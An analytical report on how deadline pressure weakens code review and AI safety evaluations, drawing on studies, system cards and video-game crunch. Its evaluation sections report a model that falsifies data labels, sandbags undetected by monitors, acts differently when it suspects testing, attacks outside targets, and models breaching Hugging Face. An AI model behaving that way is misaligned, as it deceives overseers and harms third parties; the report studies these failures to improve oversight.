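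AgileConnection estimates that new code has at least 50 defects per thousand lines. At 15 defects an hour, the reviewers would normally catch 225 of the day's 300 defects and miss 75. During the sprint there are 600 defects, but the reviewers still catch 225, so they miss 375, five times as many as before, though the amount of code has only doubled. These figures are based on a vendor's rules of thumb, and most of the defects would be minor, but the number missed can grow much faster than the amount of code.

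Reading half the code properly lets through just as many defects. The reviewers miss 75 in the 6,000 lines they read and all 300 in the rest, which again makes 375. But the lab then knows which changes nobody has read and can make sure they affect things like the colour of a button rather than the safety tests. A skimmed change, by contrast, has the same approval mark as one that someone studied for an hour.

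The team could also let changes wait. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time between submission and approval:

time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

For a reviewer who can handle ten small changes a day, it gives these results:

| Changes arriving per day | Average time until approval | Average number in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
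| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

Going from 8 changes a day to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the wait four times as long. The reviewer can keep up on average, but changes arrive irregularly, and an idle hour in the morning can't be used to review the six changes that arrive that afternoon. A backlog also takes longer to clear at the higher rate, because the reviewer has time for only one extra change every two days, compared with two a day at the lower rate.

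The formula assumes a single reviewer, random arrivals and a steady workload, so its exact times won't match a real team's. It doesn't apply once arrivals exceed capacity, because the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts. If a reviewer can handle 10 changes a day and 12 arrive each day during a ten-day sprint, 20 are left over at the end. Even if arrivals then fall to 8 a day, clearing the backlog takes another ten days. Urgent safety fixes wait in the same queue unless someone moves them to the front.

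### AI-written code

AI coding tools can increase reviewers' workload the way a permanent sprint would. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) reports that more than 92% of OpenAI's technical staff use Codex, and that these users merge about 70% more pull requests than the rest. Nicholson works for OpenAI, and the few engineers who don't use Codex may differ from those who do in other ways. But if the output of the team in the example rose by 70%, its reviewers would have to read 680 lines an hour even without a sprint.

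The best independent evidence comes from a software company that isn't an AI lab. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The engineers reached the target after ten months. By then the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

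The reviewers mostly handled the extra code by approving more changes without comment. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The flat number of commented reviews fits the idea that reviewers have a fixed amount of attention and give less of it to each change when there is more code, although a reviewer can also read a change carefully and have no comments.

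He et al. see no sign of a sudden drop in the quality of the company's code, but they acknowledge that their measures miss incidents and problems that build up slowly. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the extra human reading may never have found much that mattered. The tools did not shorten the working week. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

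One team at OpenAI has largely stopped relying on human review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which Codex wrote every line of code, about a million in five months. People may review its pull requests but don't have to, and AI agents do almost all of the reviewing. The team merged about 1,500 pull requests of roughly 670 lines each, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. At 200 lines an hour, an engineer would need nearly 12 hours a day to read 3.5 pull requests of that length.

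Lopopolo argues that in such a project "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This is a reasonable argument for an internal tool that someone can repair the same afternoon, but it would be a poor one for a change to a training run that lasts weeks, or for a harness whose wrong score helps to approve a release. Codex also wrote the project's tests and evaluation harnesses, so people who relied on those tests were relying on Codex for both the code and the checks on it. Nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI's safety teams work this way.

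### Whether AI review saves people time

AI review can leave people with as much work as before, though AI can sometimes take over much of the extra work. Lopopolo's team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, then had Codex do most of the cleaning.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers at a large multinational company blamed their heavier review burden on larger and more numerous pull requests, pressure to be productive, and authors who took too little responsibility for what the AI wrote. A developer quoted in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) accused colleagues of sabotaging others' work by "creating work" for them. Some of the reading is also wasted, since *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites a finding that 9.9% of the methods (named blocks of code) in agents'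 pull requests disappeared during review.

People also have to judge the AI reviewer's comments. The best model that Yang and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5, made about six per change. If it reviewed all 60 daily changes in the example, the five reviewers would have about 360 comments to judge in 15 hours, or two and a half minutes for each, with no time left to read the code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers left 60% to 70% of AI review comments unresolved. In an experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems, but they did not find a greater number of serious ones or save any time.

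Accepted review suggestions can create more work later, because someone will have to read the code they add. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that accepted AI suggestions added more code and complexity than accepted human ones.

### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, collected 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. They gave each change to AI reviewers without telling them it contained a bug. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, for about three dollars per change. The best result had risen from 47.7% in five months, and the newest models tested were from July 2026, so later ones may well do better.

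Other tests give much lower figures. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench-v2* that the strongest systems detected only about a third of 584 known defects, and that Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI reviewers raised about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The tests use different models and different bugs, and the second gives no credit for real problems that the human reviewers missed, so a lab can't take a single accuracy figure from this research. To measure its own AI reviewer, it would have to plant or collect known bugs in its own code and count how many the reviewer finds.

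A lab would probably get a worse result than the 71.9%. On 800 changes to a large company's private code, the AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested did up to 25.5% worse. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, and more required knowledge of the wider project to detect. *CR-Bench* (2026) likewise found that AI reviewers often missed defects whose explanation lay outside the change. The incorrect score in the earlier harness example is a bug of this kind.

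AI review should be as good at 4 a.m. as at noon, which is an advantage during a crunch. But a crunch can still weaken AI review by making code changes larger and more mixed. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers, like people, miss more bugs in such changes.

People and AI reviewers also tend to miss some of the same bugs. In about half of the open-source changes, a human reviewer had found the bug before the merge. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of those bugs, but only 64.2% of those people found after the merge. Combining human and AI reviews would therefore miss about 18% of the bugs. If the AI's misses were independent of the humans', the figure would be about 14%. The researchers chose the half-and-half split, so neither percentage is a real-world miss rate. Adding a human reviewer still helps, since the AI alone missed 28%.

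### When the author and the reviewer are similar models

According to Nicholson, Codex reviews every pull request inside OpenAI, presumably including the many that it helped to write. A model that reviews its own code can catch careless slips, but it is less likely to catch errors based on a wrong assumption. If it mistakes a function's output for seconds instead of milliseconds when writing code, it will probably make the same mistake when reviewing that code.

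None of these studies directly compares models reviewing their own code with models reviewing someone else's. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review each change five times, then had another agent combine the reviews. Of the bugs that people had caught before the code was merged, a single review found 65.6% and the combined review found 70.4%. If the five reviews had missed bugs independently, they would together have found over 99%. The combining agent may have discarded some correct findings, but most of the gap is probably due to the model repeatedly missing the same bugs.

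Using models from different companies did not help here. Three reviews by three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, found 66.8% of these bugs after merging, while three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol found 68.0%. Some bugs may be hard for every current model. A human reviewer might add more, because they can ask the author what the code is for or remember what went wrong last time.

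AI reviewers also tend to believe what the author tells them. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the change description and a code comment both described what a condition should do, but the code did something else. Every model approved it. Human reviewers can make this mistake too, but an AI author can attach a clear, confident description to every change, whether or not the code matches it, and an AI reviewer that accepts the description has not really checked the code.

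Yang and colleagues conclude that AI can write and review code without human supervision only for narrow changes with minor consequences. A lab that followed this advice would reserve its human reviewers' limited hours for reward code, evaluation harnesses, access rules and system prompts. During a sprint, it would also have to stop engineers from classing changes to these as minor to get them merged by midnight.

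## What is lost when safety evaluation is shortened

When a lab cuts a safety evaluation from months to days, it mostly loses work such as building tests for new dangers, finding out what the model can do at its best, and working out why a result looks odd. It may still complete as many test runs, because computers can run thousands of tests overnight.

### Which steps take human days

| Step | What more computing can speed up | What still takes people's time |
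|---|---|---|
| Building the test | Producing variations of an existing test | Deciding what could go wrong and checking that the test measures it |
| Drawing out the model's full ability | Trying many prompts and settings | Finding out what is holding the model back |
| Running the test | Nearly everything | Repairing runs that break |
| Reading transcripts | Having another model flag suspicious ones | Judging the flagged ones and a sample of the rest |
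| Investigating oddities | Repeating the test with one thing changed | Thinking of possible explanations |
| Writing up | Tables and first drafts | Checking that the results support the claims |
| Deciding | Very little | Weighing conflicting results, then fixing the model or delaying it |

Building a test can be slow and expensive no matter how many chips a lab has. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported on EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models for others. A client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find serious software flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

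The test environment also needs work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for developers before release, reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several teams added tighter internet controls and live monitoring before most testing resumed around the end of September.

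Elicitation means giving a model the instructions, tools and supporting software it needs to show its full ability. Without it, evaluators may not know whether a model failed a test because it can't do the task or because a file was missing. In 2024 the research group METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. The two models did no better than the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. A little work on the supporting software had raised their scores a lot, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR had access for ten days, which was apparently too short to fix them.

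Odd results also need a person's attention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's most capable public model, includes tests of whether a second model can spot bad behaviour from Astra's written reasoning. On one test, Astra seemed slightly easier to monitor than its predecessor. Staff read the transcripts and found that most of the apparent misses were faults in the test. But they missed a misconfigured evaluation before publication, and OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions nineteen days later.

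Suppose an evaluation takes 20 working days, eight to run the tests and 12 for the work people do. Ten times as much computing power would cut the total to 12.8 days, and no amount would cut it below 12. A lab that allows five days has to add people, do some of the human work before the model is ready, or do less of that work.

### What fewer trials cost

Cutting the number of runs matters as well, and this loss is easy to calculate. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

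(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model shows no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate is probably no higher than 0.1%. After 300, the bound is 1%. The true rate could be zero in both cases, but if people use the model a million times, the first bound allows up to about 1,000 failures and the second up to about 10,000.

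A short test is also likely to miss a rare fault. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, 3,000 trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, while 300 trials have a 26% chance.

When Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated Astra on a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). A test of only 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of missing this behaviour entirely. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, which even a tiny test would catch. Small samples therefore become less useful as models improve, because the remaining failures are rarer.

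The rule assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent. If *m* runs share each prompt and the correlation between them is *ρ*, then *n* runs are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Thirty runs on each of 100 prompts make 3,000 in total, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only about 194, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 1.5%. An evaluator who has seen no failures can't measure this correlation and has to guess it. Writing more prompts would help more than adding runs, but it takes longer.

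### What more trials cannot fix

Repeating a test does not reveal problems that the test doesn't cover. OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy in GPT-4o, and running its other tests more often would not have changed that. Even a small difference in a test's set-up can matter. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. A team with time for only the second version would have missed the 12% rate, however many times it repeated the test.

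More runs also don't help if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. In Apollo's tests, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Suppose that it falsifies labels only when it doesn't suspect a test, and that it suspects one half the time. The 17 failures would then come from 5,000 runs, so its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test would be 0.34%. If it suspected a test in 99% of runs but usually didn't write this down, the 17 failures would come from 100 runs and that rate would be 17%. An evaluator would see 17 failures in either case and couldn't tell from them which rate is right.

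The hacking exercise could instead exaggerate the danger if Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake. AISI noted that Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and it was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card. OpenAI therefore released the model before outside testers had finished interpreting one of the most worrying results.

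### Reading transcripts for rare behaviour

Reading 10,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take 833 hours, or about 21 forty-hour weeks. People can therefore read only a small share of a large evaluation, and they are not very good at spotting something that almost never appears.

One reason is that people get worse at detecting a rare signal the longer they watch for it, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s by asking volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell by roughly 10% to 15% within half an hour. The decline may be slower for evaluators, because transcripts are more interesting than a dial and evaluators can take breaks.

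Even rested people are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. After many empty images, they gave up each search sooner. Other researchers later found that some of these misses were hasty button presses, which people corrected when they had the chance, but rarity still increased misses in harder searches. Astra's false labels, at 0.17%, were several times rarer than the rarest tools in Wolfe's study.

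People miss more when they hurry. In a 2015 pilot study, Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists interpret CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at twice that speed. They made major misses in 10% of the scans at normal speed and 26.6% at double speed. Five people are too few to give a precise figure. Radiologists look at images while evaluators read text, but both search a lot of ordinary material for something that is usually absent.

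The upper bound on the failure rate is weaker when the reader misses some failures. If a reader notices a share *d* of the failures, then finding none in *n* transcripts gives an upper bound of about 3/(*n* × *d*). With 3,000 transcripts and a detection rate of 70%, the bound is 0.14%. With 300 transcripts and a detection rate of 50%, it is 2%. In this example, a deadline that reduced both the number of transcripts and the care taken over each one would loosen the bound fourteenfold.

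Using an AI model to sort the transcripts first can help a great deal. Suppose a filter picks 200 of the 10,000 transcripts, including 15 of the 17 bad ones. Reading those 200 takes about 17 hours, and failures make up 7.5% of them, so they should be easier to notice. Two failures would still go unread. A filter could also miss far more. OpenAI found that the first layer of its own monitoring system caught almost none of the cases in which Astra followed an instruction to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge.

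Transcripts are getting harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from the institute's pre-release tests that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The institute had found that Astra reasons in a compressed style, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear. Reading a transcript carefully presumably takes longer than it did a few years ago.

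### From six months to a few days

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the best-documented early case. Its preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, completed its evaluations in one week, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. To do this, the team began practice runs a few weeks before the launch date and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Company leaders agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, they would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

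These were sensible ways to save time, and the fallback version meant that a bad result need not delay the launch. But analysis could not start until the results came in, and the team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse them. A representative of the preparedness team said that the week had been sufficient, though "squeezed", and that it was not the best way to work. Even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass, so their complaints are evidence of a poor process rather than a dangerous model. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

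Short windows continued in 2025. In February, METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate a model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* compares this with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model as o3 and says that people involved in the testing described less thorough tests and too few resources. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. If that is right, a one-week evaluation would probably have missed them.

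METR's experience with o3 supports the testers' complaint. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it evaluated the model in "a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software. It expected that more work on elicitation could produce higher scores, so a published result for a dangerous capability may understate the risk.

### OpenAI's defence of faster testing

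Johannes Heidecke, who was head of safety systems at OpenAI, told the Financial Times that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened its evaluations, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks.

This argument has some merit. Six months is a generous baseline, since OpenAI was still working out how to test such a model in 2023 and could reuse many of the tests afterwards. Automation also allows evaluations that would be impractical by hand. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks by its employees and had a model check the results for misbehaviour. At five minutes a task, one person would have needed more than two years of full-time work. OpenAI also uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, for some of its red-teaming, and it can keep going when a tired person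 might stop.

But automation alone can't plausibly explain a cut from six months to five days. That is a 36-fold reduction, so work that needs people would have to make up less than 3% of the original evaluation. Reusing old tests, hiring more evaluators and preparing in advance could explain much of the rest. None of these helps much with abilities that nobody expected, and the GPT-4 tester's two months matter most for those.

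Heidecke's defence seems convincing for repeated tests of known risks but weak for the search for new ones. OpenAI could strengthen it by publishing how many days into past evaluations testers found each serious problem. If they found nearly all of them in the first week, a short window would miss few serious problems.

### Grok 4's missing report

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the report in which developers normally describe a model's risks and tests. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that xAI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be transparent about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival lab Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless"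 and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly. xAI published a model card the following month.

xAI's safety team had two or three people, so it may have had time to run tests but not to write them up. The missing report therefore does not prove that the tests were missing or rushed. But outsiders need the report to spot gaps in the tests, and by August people had been using the model for weeks. Users had already found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and xAI had changed the model's instructions to deal with this.

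### Outside testers in 2026

Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now had far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. More computing power should make running tests fast, but outside testers can't benefit from it without enough access to the model.

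Developers give this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies, and he attributed short testing windows and limited access to this. A tester who needs an invitation to test the next model has a reason not to complain about getting only three days with the current one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out rules on confidentiality, payment and publication but no minimum testing time. It also describes how outside reviewers, given several weeks to examine OpenAI's methods for testing its open-weight model gpt-oss, led the company to change its final procedure.

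The Astra system card is unusual in reporting how long testing lasted. Apollo had three days, and for two of them it had fast access to a version of the model whose full reasoning it could read. That was enough for 10,000 runs of the label task and 20,000 control runs. But because time was limited and the model was often aware of being tested, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment. AISI also reported limited testing time and could not complete its tests of how easily Astra's behaviour can be monitored when it works as an agent over many steps.

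The three days were only part of the evaluation, since OpenAI had done much more testing of its own and had used Astra internally under monitoring. But Astra was the first model OpenAI rated as having reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, and independent testers did not have enough time to interpret their results.

The reported windows measure different things, so they don't form a clean trend:

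| Model | Who tested | Time reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | OpenAI's testers | Six months | City AM |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Sun Journal |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access to an earlier version one week before release | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI's testers | Days | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | Three days | OpenAI |
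| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | "Limited", no figure | OpenAI |

These figures all concern OpenAI's models, partly because its staff have talked to reporters and its system cards describe outside tests in some detail. Other labs may allow more or less time for testing.

Outside testers sometimes get no time at all, for reasons unrelated to crunch. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic did not submit its latest model to AISI before release. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would lose early access to both companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share them. The administration reversed that decision by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing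 of AI models* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that the release date is the wrong deadline for safety testing, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026, which supports his argument. Testing during training would also spread the work over more weeks, although evaluators would have to repeat some tests on the finished model.

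### Stress leave at the UK AI Security Institute

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several AISI employees had taken leave or received professional counselling because of mental health difficulties. According to *Are we making a monster?* (Lee, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews that summarises the report, four people familiar with the matter attributed these difficulties to the intense testing before each new model's release and to worry about the technology spreading and improving faster than expected.

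A longer test window or more staff should reduce the stress caused by tight schedules. Neither would do much for a tester who works 40 hours a week and goes home frightened by what the models can do, and seeing more test results might even make that person feel worse. The two kinds of stress can also reinforce each other, because a deadline is harder to bear when the tester believes that a missed fault could be catastrophic.

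The institute also had an unusually hard summer. It was investigating its own incident and rebuilding its test environment, and its access to new American models was in doubt. This evidence is too weak to attribute the leave mainly to short test windows, and "several" employees is hard to interpret without knowing how many take such leave in a normal year.

The report makes it harder to treat outside testing as protection against crunch inside the labs. AISI doesn't sell models and has no launches of its own, but its staff still work to the developers' release dates. If two labs launch in the same fortnight, the same few specialists have to test both models, and someone who has never run the tests can't replace a colleague on leave in that time.

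## Crunch and buggy launches in the video game industry

Among industries with a long public record, video games are probably the closest comparison to AI labs. Studios make complex software for launch dates they announce well in advance, many of their staff love the product, and overtime has been common for decades. Bad launches are also easy to spot, because the website Metacritic averages critics' scores for each game and players post videos of faults within hours. The record links crunch to bad launches, but it is much less clear that crunch causes them, because teams are more likely to crunch when a project is already late.

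### How common crunch is now

The most recent figures come from the Game Developers Conference's annual survey, *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), which covers more than 2,300 people. According to *GDC*, a summary of the survey in the newsletter GameDev Reports, 59% of employees work at least 40 hours a week and 11% work more than 50. The first figure mostly counts people with full-time jobs, so the second is more useful for measuring crunch.

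GDC's *2025 State of the Game Industry* (2025) reported that working hours were rising. The share of developers working 40 hours a week or less had fallen to 57%, according to Game Industry Library. GDC changed its survey in 2026 and advises against comparing the new results with those from earlier years.

Weekly averages can hide crunch. Someone who works 42 hours a week for most of the year and 75 hours a week for the last eight weeks before a launch averages only 47. The International Game Developers Association (IGDA) asks about crunch directly, and 28% of the 777 people in its survey reported it (Weststar and Lentini, 2024, *Developer Satisfaction Survey 2023*). Another 25% reported overtime that nobody called crunch, according to GamesMarkt's *Crunch or Long Hours Expected as a Normal Part of the Job*.

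In 2015, 62% of respondents said that their job involved crunch, according to Byron (2016) in *Crunch*. By 2021, the share reporting crunch was 33%, according to Insider Gaming. Some of this fall is probably real, but some may be a change in what people call it, since 53% still reported either crunch or overtime under another name in 2023.

### Cyberpunk 2077

The Polish company CD Projekt announced the role-playing game Cyberpunk 2077 in 2012 but began full development only in late 2016. The most detailed account of what followed is Bloomberg's *Inside Cyberpunk 2077's Disastrous Rollout* (2021), which draws on interviews with more than 20 current and former staff, most of them anonymous. The team had to write most of a new engine, the software on which a game runs, while making the game. Adrian Jakubiak, a former audio programmer, recalled that when a colleague asked how the company could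 finish a harder project in the same time as its previous one, someone answered that they would figure it out along the way.

In June 2019 CD Projekt announced that the game would come out on 16 April 2020. Some developers expected it to be ready in 2022, and staff placed bets on when the company would announce a delay. Co-founder Marcin Iwiński had promised that year to keep to a "non-obligatory crunch policy", according to PC Gamer's *Cyberpunk 2077 studio is crunching ahead of the game's November release* (2020). More than a dozen workers told Bloomberg that managers or colleagues pressured them into overtime anyway. Jakubiak sometimes worked up to 13 hours a day, five days a week.

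The company moved the launch to September 2020 and then to 19 November. In June, CD Projekt (2020) told investors that it truly believed this was the final date. The Star's *‘Cyberpunk 2077’ publisher orders six-day weeks ahead of game debut* (2020) reported that on 28 September the company made six-day weeks mandatory until the launch. Den of Geek's *Cyberpunk 2077 Developers Begin Controversial Crunch Schedule Despite Studio Promises* quotes an email to staff in which the head of the studio, Adam Badowski, admitted that the mandate contradicted the company's promise and his own belief that crunch should never be the answer.

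In October CD Projekt declared the game ready to go onto discs, although staff were still finding major bugs. It then postponed the launch by three more weeks, to 10 December, to make final improvements to the versions for older consoles, the PlayStation 4 and Xbox One. It told investors that Sony and Microsoft had already certified those versions, and that the game ran well on PCs and the newest consoles.

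Despite those improvements, the game was almost unplayable on the older consoles, according to Bloomberg, and players shared videos of tiny trees covering the screen and characters without trousers. Early reviews of the PlayStation and Xbox versions averaged 52 and 55 out of 100, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Cyberpunk 2077 developers were updating the last gen version*. A week after the launch, Sony withdrew the game from the PlayStation Store and offered refunds, which Bloomberg called unprecedented. CD Projekt's shares fell 30% between the launch and mid-January, even though the game sold 13 million copies in its first ten days.

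Sony put the game back on sale in June 2021. *One year after Cyberpunk 2077 made its debut* (Krasuski, 2021) reported that December that the company was still struggling and its shares were down. CD Projekt released a version for the newest consoles in February 2022, so the developers who had expected the game to be ready in 2022 were roughly right. A large update in September 2023 overhauled much of the game and helped restore its reputation, but it did not come to the PlayStation 4 or Xbox One, where the launch had gone worst.

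### What testers and managers knew

Iwiński said in January 2021 that the company's tests had not shown many of the problems that players met. Developers told Bloomberg that staff had found many of the common ones but had no time to fix them. Badowski objected that Bloomberg's 20 sources, some of whom had left, might not speak for the whole team, as Tom's Guide's *Cyberpunk 2077 development disaster just exposed by staff* (2021) reports. His objection is fair when it comes to morale, since more than 500 developers worked on the game inside the company. It matters less to the question of whether anyone knew about the bugs, which a few people with access to the test results could answer.

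The board had already conceded much of this on a call with investors four days after the launch. CD Projekt's joint chief executive, Adam Kiciński, said that the board had been too focused on releasing the game and had "ignored the signals" that the older consoles needed more time. Michał Nowakowski, the board member responsible for publishing, denied on the same call that the pressure to meet the date had been greater than normal. But by then the company had missed three dates, and Bloomberg's sources said that management had long wanted to launch before the new consoles arrived.

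Several checks weakened at once. During the pandemic, most developers worked at home without the special consoles needed for testing, so they played the game on PCs. Outside testing companies could work only from their own test centres, which reduced the number of testers, although Kiciński did not consider this a major cause. Sony and Microsoft certified a game with serious faults, and Nowakowski assumed they had trusted the company to fix them by release. Reviewers received the console version one day before launch because the team was still changing it.

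Long hours could have contributed to Cyberpunk 2077's problems at launch. Bloomberg describes the programmers as exhausted by the end, and they may have added bugs while fixing others. But rested programmers would still have had the same new engine, old consoles and release date. The most damaging mistake seems to have been the decision to release a game with known faults. Unrealistic deadlines can cause both crunch and bugs, and Schreier (2020), in *Sony pulls Cyberpunk 2077 video game from PlayStation store after user complaints*, reports that current and former staff all blamed deadlines that the board had set and that had never been realistic.

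### The Game Outcomes Project

The largest attempt to measure the link between crunch and results was a 2014 survey by the Game Outcomes Project, a group of developers and researchers. The group asked developers roughly 120 questions about their latest team project and received 771 responses (Tozour, Wegbreit et al., 2014). Only 302 responses were complete, and 273 of those described a game that the studio had not cancelled or abandoned.

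Each person rated the game's delays, its return on investment, its reviews and how far it met the team's own goals. The researchers converted each rating to a number from 0 to 1 and combined them into a score out of 100:

score = 25 × (delays + return + reviews + internal goals),

where 1 is the best result, so a game that came out on time gets 1 for delays.

In the project's fourth article, which appears with Tozour, Wegbreit and colleagues (2015), in *The Game Outcomes Project, Part 5*, they compared this score with five statements about overtime:

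| Statement | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|
| I worked a lot of overtime | −0.24 |
| I often worked overtime because I had to or felt pressured to | −0.30 |
| The team seemed stuck in never-ending crunch | −0.47 |
| Any overtime was due to leaders' poor planning of the project's size | −0.36 |
| I worked overtime only when I volunteered | +0.36 |

A correlation of −0.24 means the amount of overtime accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores, and −0.47 means about 22%. Among people who strongly agreed that their crunch never ended, 41% had worked on a very unsuccessful game (a score below 40) and 4% on a very successful one (above 80). Among those who strongly disagreed, the figures were 9% and 23%. Results were better when people had volunteered for their overtime, but even then games made with little overtime did better than those made with a lot.

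Projects lose points for being late, and late projects tend to crunch, so part of the correlation between crunch and low scores comes from the scoring method. To address this, the researchers looked at reviews and financial return separately and still found negative correlations. A harder problem is that the same person rated both the overtime and the result, so someone bitter about a project may exaggerate both the hours and the failure. The survey also did not count bugs, so it can't show whether crunch makes software less reliable.

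### Post-mortems

Many studios publish a post-mortem after a launch, an article in which a manager or senior developer describes what went right and wrong. *Crunch Time* (Edholm, Lidström and colleagues, 2017) draws on 78 of these post-mortems and on interviews with five people at four European studios. Crunch came up in 35 of the post-mortems (45%). The researchers sorted most of these cases by how long the crunch lasted and when it happened.

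Crunch lasted for most of the project in 15 cases. These post-mortems described the worst effects on the game, including shortcuts that led to bugs and tired staff who created new bugs while fixing old ones. Ten studios crunched only in the last weeks. Some got a smoother game or extra features as a result, others got more bugs, and two still missed their deadlines. Six studios had several crunches of up to two weeks each. Their post-mortems reported only good effects on the game and its schedule, though the staff still felt stressed and frustrated.

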